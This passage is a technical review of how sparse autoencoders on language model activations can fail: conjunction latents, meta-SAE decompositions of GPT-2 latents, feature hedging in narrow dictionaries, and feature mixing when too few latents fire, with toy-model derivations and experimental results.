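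Precision and recall were mostly between 0.8 and 1. The clearest shortfall was with 10 features and a narrow dictionary, where recall fell but precision stayed close to 1. This means some expected latents were missing and new ones had not replaced them. Bolik and colleagues tentatively attribute this to feature hedging.

Ten features form only 45 pairs, so a dictionary with 100 latents has room for every pair as well as the 10 features. Latents for these pairs would reduce the L1 penalty, since each pair occurs on 4% of inputs and the strengths are fixed. But the high scores indicate that conjunction latents were uncommon, so training evidently doesn't always find a shortcut that lowers the loss.

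The results for 100 features are less informative. Training inputs contained 20 active features on average, so test inputs with only one or two were unlike any in the training data. With 10 features, about 30% of training inputs contained exactly two active features.

Larger versions of the experiment, with up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, also gave high scores once the dictionary was wide enough. When Bolik and colleagues took their planted directions from a dictionary trained on Gemma, the score dipped at around 200 latents, far fewer than the number of features. At that width, pairs of features both switched off expected latents and switched on unexpected ones. Conjunction latents would produce this pattern, but Bolik and colleagues suggest a more general cause, a dictionary wide enough to begin separating the features but too narrow to represent them all.

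None of these runs planted two features that co-occur more often than chance but also appear separately, which is the case Till had in mind. The toy evidence for conjunction latents is therefore weaker than the evidence for absorption, where a single change to the firing pattern produced the failure.

### Taking GPT-2 latents apart

If latents in a wide dictionary represent combinations of features, their decoder directions should be sums of simpler directions. Leask and colleagues looked for such sums by training a second autoencoder, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first autoencoder had 49,152 latents and came from a middle layer of GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 hidden units, called meta-latents, and used an average of four to rebuild each direction.

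Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein splits into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The rugby latent splits into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R, among others. The latent for the Android operating system splits into meta-latents that include mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

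The meta-latents also resembled latents in a much narrower dictionary that Leask and colleagues had trained directly on GPT-2. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This fits the blue square example, where the wide dictionary's latents are sums of the narrow one's.

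Leask and colleagues found similar evidence when they matched latents between dictionaries of different widths by the cosine between their decoder directions. Some latents in the wider dictionary were close to several in the narrower one. Simple splitting would not produce this, because it turns one broad latent into several specific ones. Other latents, such as one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match, and adding such latents to the narrower dictionary generally improved its reconstruction. Wider dictionaries therefore add new information as well as recombining what narrower ones contain.

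The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Four parts each could not reconstruct unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space nearly as well, so the latents share a good deal of structure. Part of the remaining 45% could be specific to each latent. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong candidates were random latents, so a loose association with the right topic would often have been enough.

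None of this shows that the Einstein latent is spurious. GPT-2 might represent Einstein only as a sum of general attributes, which the autoencoder merged. Or it might have an Einstein feature whose direction is close to those of related concepts. It might also have both an Einstein feature and the general ones, with the Einstein latent absorbing the general features, as latent 1085 in Gemma seemed to absorb the S direction for "short". The capital E among Einstein's parts looks very much like absorption. Most of the other parts would also fit Max Planck, so a model that can distinguish the two physicists must represent something more.

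The second autoencoder takes only decoder directions as input, not data on when the latents fire, so it can't show whether the latents for scientists or Germany stay off when the Einstein latent fires. Leask and colleagues attribute the compositions to the sparsity penalty, but the study doesn't isolate the cause, since all their GPT-2 dictionaries used the same penalty. They also note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

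Counting which latents fire together would miss the clearest cases of latents that combine features. In Till's solution, the combined latent never fires with the latents for its parts, so the counts would show three mutually exclusive latents, just as they would for three unrelated concepts.

### What happens when a shovel is yellow

Bolik and colleagues tested whether adding adjectives to a noun changes which latents fire on that noun in language models. They compared prompts such as "This is a shovel." and "This is a yellow shovel." If latents stand for separate properties, those for the shovel should still fire when the shovel is yellow. The test used 200 nouns or noun phrases with up to five adjectives each, on models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

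Adding adjectives typically stopped 20% to 60% of the noun's latents from firing, and the first adjective usually had the largest effect. The share also grew with layer depth, levelling off at around 50% in the deeper layers after one adjective. In the toy data, by contrast, a sufficiently wide dictionary kept most of the expected latents.

Conjunction latents could cause these losses, if a latent for yellow shovels replaced one for shovels. The distinguishing evidence would be a new latent that fires for "yellow shovel" and for neither word in other combinations, but the lost-latent rate counts only latents that disappear. Some losses may also be correct. The noun directly follows the article in "a shovel" but not in "a yellow shovel", so if the model represents this difference, a latent that tracks it should switch off. Such changes would also help explain why the first adjective matters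 most.

Bolik and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was interference, in which the adjective's features overlap with the noun's and push some latents below their thresholds. They simulated this by adding random mixtures of decoder directions to the activation for the plain noun. In some layers this caused losses of similar size, but it did not reproduce the increase with depth.

The other was absorption, which Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce. The Matryoshka dictionaries lost latents at broadly the same rate as the others, but this is only weak evidence against absorption. They were all trained on Gemma 3 and the others were all trained on different models, so the comparison changes both the model and the design. GPT-2 is a further problem because its dictionaries were TopK, so any latent that the adjective adds must push another one out.

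They also looked at the encoder's output before its threshold, to see whether the lost latents were only just inactive or strongly suppressed. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer were close to zero on the noun. In Mistral-7B, nearly all were clearly negative. Neither result is evidence against conjunction latents. In the encoder above, the latent for A alone receives exactly 0 when both features are present, and a larger negative weight on B would make that value negative and also keep the latent inactive.

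### Does the model have its own feature for the combination?

A language model could plausibly have separate features for some combinations. The meaning of "hot dog" can't be inferred from "hot" and "dog", so a separate feature for it would help a model predict text. If the model has that feature, a latent that fires only for "hot dog" is a success. A separate feature for "yellow shovel" is less obviously useful, but a researcher's intuition about what would be useful to a model is poor evidence of what the model represents.

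There is a way to test this that does not depend on the autoencoder. Collect activations from four groups of inputs, with both features present, only A, only B and neither. Average each group and compute the interaction contrast:

$$I = \text{mean}(AB) - \text{mean}(A\text{ only}) - \text{mean}(B\text{ only}) + \text{mean}(\text{neither})$$

If the features merely add, the four means are $b + f_A + f_B$, $b + f_A$, $b + f_B$ and $b$, and everything cancels. If the model adds a further direction $f_{AB}$ only when both features are present, the contrast equals $f_{AB}$. For a property with strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, the contrast along its direction is:

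| Property | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A contrast of zero therefore rules out a separate direction for the combination, at least on average over these inputs, and a latent that fires only for A and B together would then be spurious. A nonzero contrast is harder to interpret because it doesn't distinguish "A and B" from "A or B" or from "exactly one". These differ only by multiples of A and B and by the sign and size of the remaining term.

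The last property in the table is known as XOR, and it was discussed at length under the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*. Its author set out to refute the claim that language models represent the XOR of any two features, even when it has no apparent use. The test used statements about cities that began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", half of which contained the word "not". The author trained a linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. If the model represented the two features only as a sum, a linear probe could classify at most three of the four equally sized groups correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. The probe was almost perfect, as were probes for the other pairs that the author tried. After the author shuffled the model's weights, the probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75%, although the individual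 words remained easy to detect. The effect therefore depends on what the model learned in training.

If this is typical, the interaction contrast will differ from zero for many pairs that nobody would call a feature. One commenter suggested that if the same attention heads (the components that copy information between tokens) help compute both A and B, each feature may be represented slightly differently when the other is present. A probe can exploit a small but consistent difference in high-dimensional activations, so it could detect the combination even if the model doesn't use it.

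The evidence that models generally do this is mixed. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model, pairing the name with the sentiment of product reviews, reached over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR. Another reported that Pythia-70m passed 75% only in its last layer, at one stage of training. Even in LLaMA, the XOR was much less prominent than the features it combined. "Not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third directions of greatest variance, while the XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward. Another commenter proposed using this difference in prominence to separate basic features from derived ones, since a model should devote less capacity to less useful combinations.

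The size and direction of the contrast therefore matter more than whether it is exactly zero. A spurious conjunction latent writes $f_A + f_B$, which has a length of 1.41. If the contrast has a length of 0.1, nearly all of what the latent writes is the sum of the two features. A researcher could also measure the contrast for arbitrary pairs, such as "Alice" and "not", to see whether the pair in question stands out.

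The contrast can be nonzero without a third feature. If A and B only become weaker together, each falling from 1 to 0.8, the contrast is $-0.2f_A - 0.2f_B$, which lies in the plane of the two original features. A component outside that plane is better evidence that the model has something extra, although interference could also produce one.

A model may also have a real feature for the combination of A and B, which the autoencoder merges with the features for A and B. When all three features are active at strength 1 and at right angles to each other, three separate latents incur a sparsity penalty of 3, whereas one latent for their sum incurs only $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. That latent has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the three features. Neither "spurious" nor "real" would fully describe it, because the combination does exist in the model but has a different direction from the latent.

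To test separately whether the model uses the extra component, a researcher could remove the direction of the contrast and measure how the model's answer changes, as in the first-letter study.

To measure the contrast accurately, the four groups must differ only in A and B. If texts about yellow shovels are more often about toys, the contrast will include some of the model's toy feature. With 100 inputs per group, sampling noise gives the contrast an expected length of about a fifth of the typical distance between an activation and its group's mean, even if the features only add. Randomly reassigning inputs to the groups would show how much of the measured length is noise.

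Features that nearly always occur together pose the worst problem, because one or both may almost never appear alone. A conjunction latent also reduces the sparsity penalty most for these pairs. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting two co-occurring features in real activations, or by building a transformer from a program that specifies whether it computes the conjunction.

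## Feature directions distorted when the dictionary is too narrow

Absorption and conjunction latents increase sparsity by describing an input with fewer latents, whereas feature hedging can occur without any sparsity penalty. If a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, the latent for one feature takes on part of the other's direction, because this lowers the average reconstruction error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, described the failure in toy models and then looked for it in dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

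### Two features and one latent

The smallest example has one latent and two features at right angles, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with strength 1 whenever it fires. Feature $f_2$ is a child of $f_1$, so it never occurs without $f_1$. Suppose $f_1$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both features occur on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for different mixtures of the two directions and found that it was lowest at a direction between $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. This minimum can also be calculated by hand.

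Suppose the autoencoder has no biases and is tied, which means that the latent's encoder and decoder share one direction $l$ of length 1. The reconstruction is then $(l \cdot x)\,l$, and the squared error is $\|x\|^2 - (l \cdot x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - l^\top M\, l, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal of $M$, the second-moment matrix, records how often each feature occurs, and the off-diagonal entry records how often they occur together. The first term is 0.5 whatever the latent does, so the best $l$ is the one that makes $l^\top M\, l$ largest, which is the top eigenvector of $M$. Its angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ satisfies

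$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2M_{12}}{M_{11} - M_{22}} = \frac{0.2}{0.3}$$

This gives an angle of about 17 degrees, or $l \approx 0.96f_1 + 0.29f_2$. The average error is 0.07, compared with 0.10 for a latent that points exactly along $f_1$.

The correct latent has no error when $f_1$ occurs alone and an error of 1 when both features occur. Tilting it adds an error of 0.08 in the first case and lowers the error to 0.45 in the second. The first case is three times as common, but the tilt still lowers the overall error because squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

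For any parent and child of this kind, $\tan 2\theta$ is twice the probability that both features occur, divided by the probability that the parent occurs without the child. The angle is zero only if the child never occurs. Swapping the two probabilities in the example raises the angle to 40 degrees, and the latent then represents the two features almost equally.

An L1 penalty doesn't help. With a coefficient of 0.1, it moves the minimum by less than 0.2 degrees, away from $f_1$. The child never occurs without the parent, so including some of $f_2$ in the encoder doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs.

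### Why independent features escape

Most autoencoders also have a decoder bias, a constant vector added to every reconstruction. Without one, even independent features would mix. If $f_1$ occurs on 25% of inputs and $f_2$ independently on 20%, both occur on 5%, and by the calculation above, the latent tilts by 32 degrees.

With a bias, the reconstructions lie on a line that no longer has to pass through the origin. The best line runs along the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, whose off-diagonal entry is

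$$P(\text{both}) - P(f_1)\,P(f_2)$$

This is zero for independent features, so the latent can point exactly along $f_1$. The bias compensates for the missing latent by always adding $0.2f_2$, which lowers the average error on $f_2$ from 0.20 to 0.16. Chanin and colleagues found this in their trained autoencoder, where the latent matched $f_1$ and the bias pointed along $f_2$ with length 0.2. They describe the bias as a latent that is always on, which puts it in a hierarchy with every feature.

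Adding a bias doesn't correct the distortion for the parent and child. In the first example, their covariance is $0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, and the best angle increases slightly to 19 degrees.

### Four firing patterns

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent autoencoders on two features in a 50-dimensional space. Feature $f_1$ fired on 25% of inputs in every experiment, and only the firing pattern of $f_2$ changed.

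| Relation | P of $f_2$ with $f_1$ | P of $f_2$ without $f_1$ | Covariance | Share of $f_2$ in the latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None | Nothing to remove |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.038 | Positive | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.019 | Positive | Sometimes |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.019 | Negative | No |

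The mixing has the same sign as the covariance. In the hierarchical case, the latent's cosine with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its cosine with $f_1$ in both the encoder and the decoder, which is consistent with the ratio of 0.25 that the covariance calculation predicts.

Even when the features are positively correlated, $f_2$ sometimes occurs alone. A latent that includes some of $f_2$ fires on those inputs, which adds to the L1 penalty. Mixing occurred at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1, though a strong penalty prevents mixing only if the correlation is weak enough. When the features are negatively correlated, the latent subtracts some of $f_2$. This doesn't make it fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage the negative component. Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most topics rarely appear together.

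When Chanin and colleagues added a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both features perfectly in the two correlated cases, even at the low penalty, so the lack of a latent had caused the mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports a similar result with 50 planted features and 25 latents. The latents were cleanest when the average number of active latents was close to the number of active features among the 25 most common ones, but even then they contained parts of the rarer features. Allowing too few latents to fire is a separate problem that causes further mixing.

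Hedging can be hard to detect from when a latent fires. In the hierarchical case, the latent still fires exactly when $f_1$ is present, so its F1 score can be 1 while its cosine similarity with $f_1$ is 0.97. In the positively correlated case, if the latent fires whenever either feature is present, its precision drops to 0.77. The cosine similarities are high because each latent mixes in only one other feature. A latent in a language model could contain small parts of many missing features, and Chanin and colleagues expect the result to look like noise.

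### How hedging differs from absorption

The same parent and child features can produce hedging or absorption, depending on the autoencoder's width. Hedging occurs when there is only one latent. Adding a second returns the parent latent's decoder direction to $f_1$, but the sparsity penalty then favours absorption.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
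| Latents | One feature has none of its own | Both features have one |
| Relation required | Any correlation | Hierarchy |
| Encoder and decoder | Change in the same way | Change differently |
| Wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

A researcher therefore can't avoid both failures by choosing the right width, since narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging.

The symmetry also affects how to measure hedging. Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, and argue that it can't explain their results on Pythia-160m because the median cosine between the two was 0.94. But the encoder and decoder of the tied latent in the first example have a cosine of exactly 1, even though the latent points 17 degrees away from the feature. So a high cosine isn't evidence against hedging as Chanin and colleagues define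 it.

### The trade-off in Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but their first few latents form a narrow dictionary, which makes those latents prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues showed this trade-off in a toy model with one parent feature, present in 25% of inputs, and three child features, each present in 15% of the inputs that contain the parent. The inner dictionary had a single latent, and a coefficient $\beta$ set the weight of its loss.

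At $\beta = 0$, the design reduces to an ordinary autoencoder, and the parent's encoder acquired negative components along the children, as in absorption. When only the inner loss could change the parent's latent, these components were positive. At $\beta = 0.25$, the two effects nearly cancelled. All the runs started from the correct solution, so they show which way training moves the latents from there, but not whether training would reach that solution from a different start.

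The balance between absorption and hedging depends on how common each child is. When the three children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single value of $\beta$ suited them all. The best value, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

The team then trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The smallest of the five nested dictionaries had 128 latents. The team set the weight on each dictionary's loss to a fixed multiple of the weight on the next larger one's, so a multiplier of 1 gave a standard Matryoshka autoencoder and 0 gave an ordinary one. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary 0.32 times the weight of the largest, beat both on several benchmark measures, including how well a single latent classifies a concept. Absorption also stayed low.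 Scores on a test of removing unwanted concepts improved at higher multipliers, but scores on a closely related test did not, and the team couldn't explain the difference.

These results fit the trade-off, but none of the measures isolates hedging. The trade-off does not make Matryoshka autoencoders a poor choice overall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these autoencoders matched the planted features better than the other designs did on artificial data with four times as many features as latents. Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 3 use a Matryoshka loss, as Bolik and colleagues note, so any hedging in the inner levels would affect dictionaries in current use.

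### Adding latents to a language-model dictionary

Nobody can measure the angle between a latent and the true feature in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues tested a prediction about enlarging the dictionary. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part, moving the old latent's decoder direction along the new latent's. Absorption would change only the old latent's encoder, so it shouldn't cause this movement.

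The test starts with a trained dictionary of $L$ latents. The team made an extended version with 64 additional latents, then trained both versions on the same further text. Comparing the two removes changes that would have happened with more training anyway. For each original latent $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the decoder direction in the extended version minus the direction in the unextended one, with both scaled to length 1. The hedging degree is

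$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the span of the 64 new decoder directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects onto the span of 64 random ones. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the random projection keeps about a sixth of an arbitrary vector's length. If a decoder direction moves by 0.30 and the part of that movement within the new span has length 0.20, that latent contributes about $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$.

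The initial training used 250 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and the continuation used another 250 million. Dictionary widths ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging degree fell as width increased and was especially high in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It stayed above zero in every autoencoder, including the widest.

Very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders, but the effect was small compared with width's. The choice of layer also made little difference. BatchTopK autoencoders scored higher than L1 ones, perhaps because the L1 penalty removes some of the positive mixing, as it did in the toy model. The score also depends on how many latents the researcher adds. In one dictionary with 8,192 latents, the score kept rising until about 250 had been added, so scores can be compared only between tests that add the same number.

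### A latent for stylesheet links

Chanin and colleagues examined one case of this movement by adding a single latent to an L1 dictionary with 8,192 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. After training on another 250 million tokens, the new latent fired on code that links a web page to a stylesheet, the file that controls the page's appearance. Among the existing latents, latent 3094 had the largest decrease in its component along the new latent's direction. It fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that describes how a linked file relates to the page.

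Stylesheets are one of several kinds of file that pages link with "rel", so the two latents look like a parent and child. The search used only the decoder directions, so such a close match in meaning is unlikely to be a coincidence. The parent also lost some of the child's direction when the child got its own latent, as expected from hedging. But this is the most extreme of 8,192 latents in one dictionary, so it is weak evidence about the typical case.

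### Does the movement show hedging?

The conditions for hedging plausibly hold in language models, but the experiments don't measure them directly. Chanin and colleagues infer that dictionaries are too narrow from earlier evidence that even very wide ones miss features, and they expect nearly every feature to be correlated with some others. The hedging degree does test a specific prediction, and the comparison with an unextended dictionary makes it unlikely that insufficient training explains the movement.

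The random baseline is less convincing because language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and learned decoder directions are likely to reflect this. Even unrelated changes in a decoder direction could therefore overlap more with 64 learned directions than with 64 random ones. A stricter baseline would use latents learned in a separate training run. Without one, a small positive score in a wide dictionary is weak evidence of hedging. The evidence is stronger in very narrow dictionaries. In a preliminary version of the test, which grew a dictionary from 64 to 512 latents, 40% to 50% of the change lay in the space spanned by the new latents, compared with about 2% for a random space.

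The decline with width may also have another explanation. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. If each new latent affected the same number of old ones, the average would fall with width even if the affected latents moved just as far. The test measures the response to 64 additions, not the total distortion from all the features that still lack latents.

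The old latent may instead move because the new one takes over some of its inputs. Suppose the model represents a property as a continuous range of directions spread evenly over a 90-degree arc. A single latent does best in the middle, at 45 degrees. With two latents, each can cover half the arc, one at 22.5 degrees and the other at 67.5. If the original latent moves to 22.5 degrees, it travels a distance of 0.39, and its component along the new latent's direction falls by 0.22. The hedging degree would count this change, even though the arc contains no separate feature that the latent had wrongly mixed in. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained L1 autoencoders on points around a circle and found that covering the circle with more latents could slightly reduce the loss. It is unknown whether language models contain enough such features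 to explain the measured movement.

Leask and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in GPT-2. When they inserted individual latents from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768, those with a cosine similarity above about 0.7 to an existing latent tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. If both latents could continue training, training would tend to move the old one away from the new one, whether the overlap came from hedging or from splitting a broad latent into more specific ones.

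Even if hedging causes the movement, the test doesn't show which direction is correct. In the toy model, the wider dictionary has one latent per feature and recovers both features. In a language model, the extra latents might represent combinations of features, as they seem to in wide GPT-2 dictionaries, and the old directions could then move further from the model's features. Leask and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct set of features to recover. The result therefore shows that decoder directions depend on dictionary width roughly as hedging predicts, but not that they are more accurate in wider dictionaries.

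The team tried to remedy hedging by switching from squared error to its square root, the length of the error, partway through training. In the first worked example, this raises the loss for the tilted latent to 0.15, while the loss for the latent along $f_1$ stays at 0.10. The switch removed hedging in the single-latent toy cases but failed in a larger toy model with 20 features and five latents when the features fired together more often. It could have provided stronger evidence of hedging in language models, but it made no clear difference to reconstruction or benchmark scores on language-model dictionaries. The team concluded that hedging there might be either too severe for the remedy to work or too slight to notice.

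A more specific test would be whether an older latent gains or loses some of the new latent's direction. The hedging degree uses only lengths, so it treats gains and losses the same. If hedging is the cause, the older latent should lose some of the new direction when the two features are positively correlated, gain some when they are negatively correlated, and change little when they are independent. Splitting a broad latent could also explain the losses, but it would not obviously explain why a latent about French poetry gained some of the direction of a new latent about web pages. Researchers could check whether the change in the older latent's direction matches how often the two latents fire together.

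## Feature directions mixed when too few latents may fire

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents may fire on each input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this as feature hedging caused by a low L0 (the average number of latents that fire per input) instead of a narrow dictionary. They argue that L0 has a correct value, that setting it too high or too low corrupts the decoder directions, and that most public autoencoders have an L0 that is too low. Most researchers instead regard L0 as a matter of preference, since a lower value gives shorter explanations but a somewhat worse reconstruction.

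### Five features, 1.8 latents

Their smallest toy model has five features at right angles in a 20-dimensional space. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so an average of two are active per input, which they call the true L0. Feature $f_0$ is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. BatchTopK autoencoders accept fractional L0 limits, so the team trained one at an L0 of 2 and another at 1.8. Across 500 inputs, the features fire about 1,000 times, but the second autoencoder has only 900 latent activations to represent them.

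When an average of 2 latents could fire, the autoencoder recovered all five features. At 1.8, training started from the correct solution and moved away from it. The latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each gained a positive component of $f_0$, but no component of each other's features. When the team made the correlations with $f_0$ negative, the $f_0$ components became negative too. Because training began at the correct solution, a failure to find it can't explain the result, so the loss itself must favour the mixture.

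### Fifty features

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and about 11 features active at a time. The team trained autoencoders with 50 latents at an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the autoencoder learned every feature exactly. At 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for common features were affected most. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others had become mixtures of features.

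When too few latents fire, the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one. When too many fire, several dictionaries reconstruct the input equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the right one. An earlier blog post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, described the same contrast in a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. With the autoencoder's L0 set to 4, it mixed the feature correlated with all the others into their latents. At 6, the errors were small and followed no pattern, but at 8 most latents were broken. Training on the sum of two reconstruction losses, one at an L0 of 4 and the other at an L0 of 8 with 20 times the weight, recovered all the features.

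The damage from too low an L0 is also harder to undo than the damage from too high an L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the 50-feature autoencoder at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11 during training, it learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. JumpReLU autoencoders avoided much of the problem in this toy model because their L0 settled near 11 across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

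### Why reconstruction plots favour the wrong dictionary

To find out why training produces mixed directions, the team built an autoencoder from the planted directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88. The trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73 at the same L0.

On an average input, the correct dictionary omits about six of the 11 active features, and each omission adds roughly 0.8 to the error. A mixed latent reduces this error by adding small amounts of the features that tend to occur with its own. The comparison is slightly unfair to the correct dictionary because it has no decoder bias. By a rough estimate, the best bias would lower its error by about 0.8, but the error would still be much higher than the mixed dictionary's.

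Researchers who propose new autoencoder designs usually plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the design with the higher curve. In the toy model, the correct dictionary reconstructs worse than the trained autoencoders at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, although their latents barely resembled the planted features. A companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, concludes that a researcher who obtained the correct dictionary would discard it based on such a plot.

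The plots are still of some use at an L0 of 11, where the trained and correct dictionaries are identical. The objection applies when L0 is too low, and nobody knows which values are too low for a language model.

### Why the correct dictionary is not a local minimum

An appendix to *Sparse but Wrong* begins with two features and two latents, where only one latent may fire on each input. Feature $f_1$ occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on another 40%, always at strength 1. A latent along $f_1$ misses $f_2$ whenever both occur, so these inputs contribute an average error of 0.4. A latent along $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$ reduces this to 0.154. The second latent can't reduce the error when both features are present, so the arithmetic is the same as for a dictionary with one latent.

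A more general theorem covers any number of features. It assumes that the features are at right angles and have positive strengths that never tie exactly. The autoencoder is a TopK design with one latent per feature, no biases, and a shared direction for each latent's encoder and decoder. Starting from the correct dictionary, tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$:

$$l_i = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

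Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is active, but latent $j$ falls outside the top $K$. If the two features have strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, the error in their plane on such an input is

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ its slope is $-2m_i m_j$. On all other inputs where latent $i$ fires, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for a small enough tilt. The slope of the average loss is therefore

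$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0$$

Suppose $m_i$ is 1 and $m_j$ is 0.8, inputs in $A$ make up 10% of the data, and latent $i$ fires without feature $j$ on another 30%. A tilt of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ lowers the loss by 0.0079 on the inputs in $A$ and raises it by 0.0007 on the others. Even if training reached the correct dictionary, the gradient would push it away again, though the theorem doesn't establish how far.

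It also does not establish the true L0 as the threshold for stability. Its condition for instability holds whenever some input has more than $K$ active features. Because the true L0 is an average, many inputs have more active features than that, so with plain TopK the correct dictionary is unstable even when $K$ equals the true L0. BatchTopK, which the toy experiments used, avoids this because it can use more latents on inputs with many active features and fewer on the rest.

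The theorem's predicted signs also don't match the results from the five-feature model. The slope is negative for every pair of features that meets the condition, correlated or not, so the theorem predicts positive mixing for all of them. In the five-feature model, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that correlation determines the sign of $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$, but the average of a product of two positive strengths can't be negative.

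Adding a decoder bias resolves the conflict, much as it did for narrow dictionaries. Suppose the bias adds $\beta f_j$ to every reconstruction, and let $S$ be the inputs on which latent $i$ fires and latent $j$ does not, with $m_j = 0$ where feature $j$ is absent. The slope becomes

$$-2\,P(S)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i(m_j - \beta) \mid S]$$

The best $\beta$ is the average strength of feature $j$ over all inputs where its latent is silent. Suppose this average is 0.2 and $m_i$ is always close to 1. If the average is 0.3 on those inputs where latent $i$ fires, a positive tilt lowers the loss. If it is 0.1, a negative tilt does. If it is still 0.2, as it would be for independent features under BatchTopK, a small tilt in either direction does not lower the loss. These predictions match the signs in the toy model.

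### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require the planted directions, so that they could measure it on a language model. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. For $L$ latents,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

The idea is that latents that absorb parts of the same features become more alike. If the features are at right angles and each latent learns one of them, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. Now suppose each latent also contains an amount $\gamma_i$ of a shared feature $g$:

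$$d_i = \sqrt{1 - \gamma_i^2}\, f_i + \gamma_i\, g$$

The cosine between two latents is then $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. If every $\gamma$ is 0.3, every pair has a cosine of 0.09. A negative component has the same effect, because the measure uses absolute values. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11.

That minimum is an experimental result. The proof only compares a clean dictionary with one kind of mixture. Some mixtures don't raise $c_{\text{dec}}$. For example, latents along $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$ are both wrong, but they are at right angles to each other. The diagonal latents in the experiment with colours and shapes were also at right angles, and a penalty on cosine similarity didn't help there.

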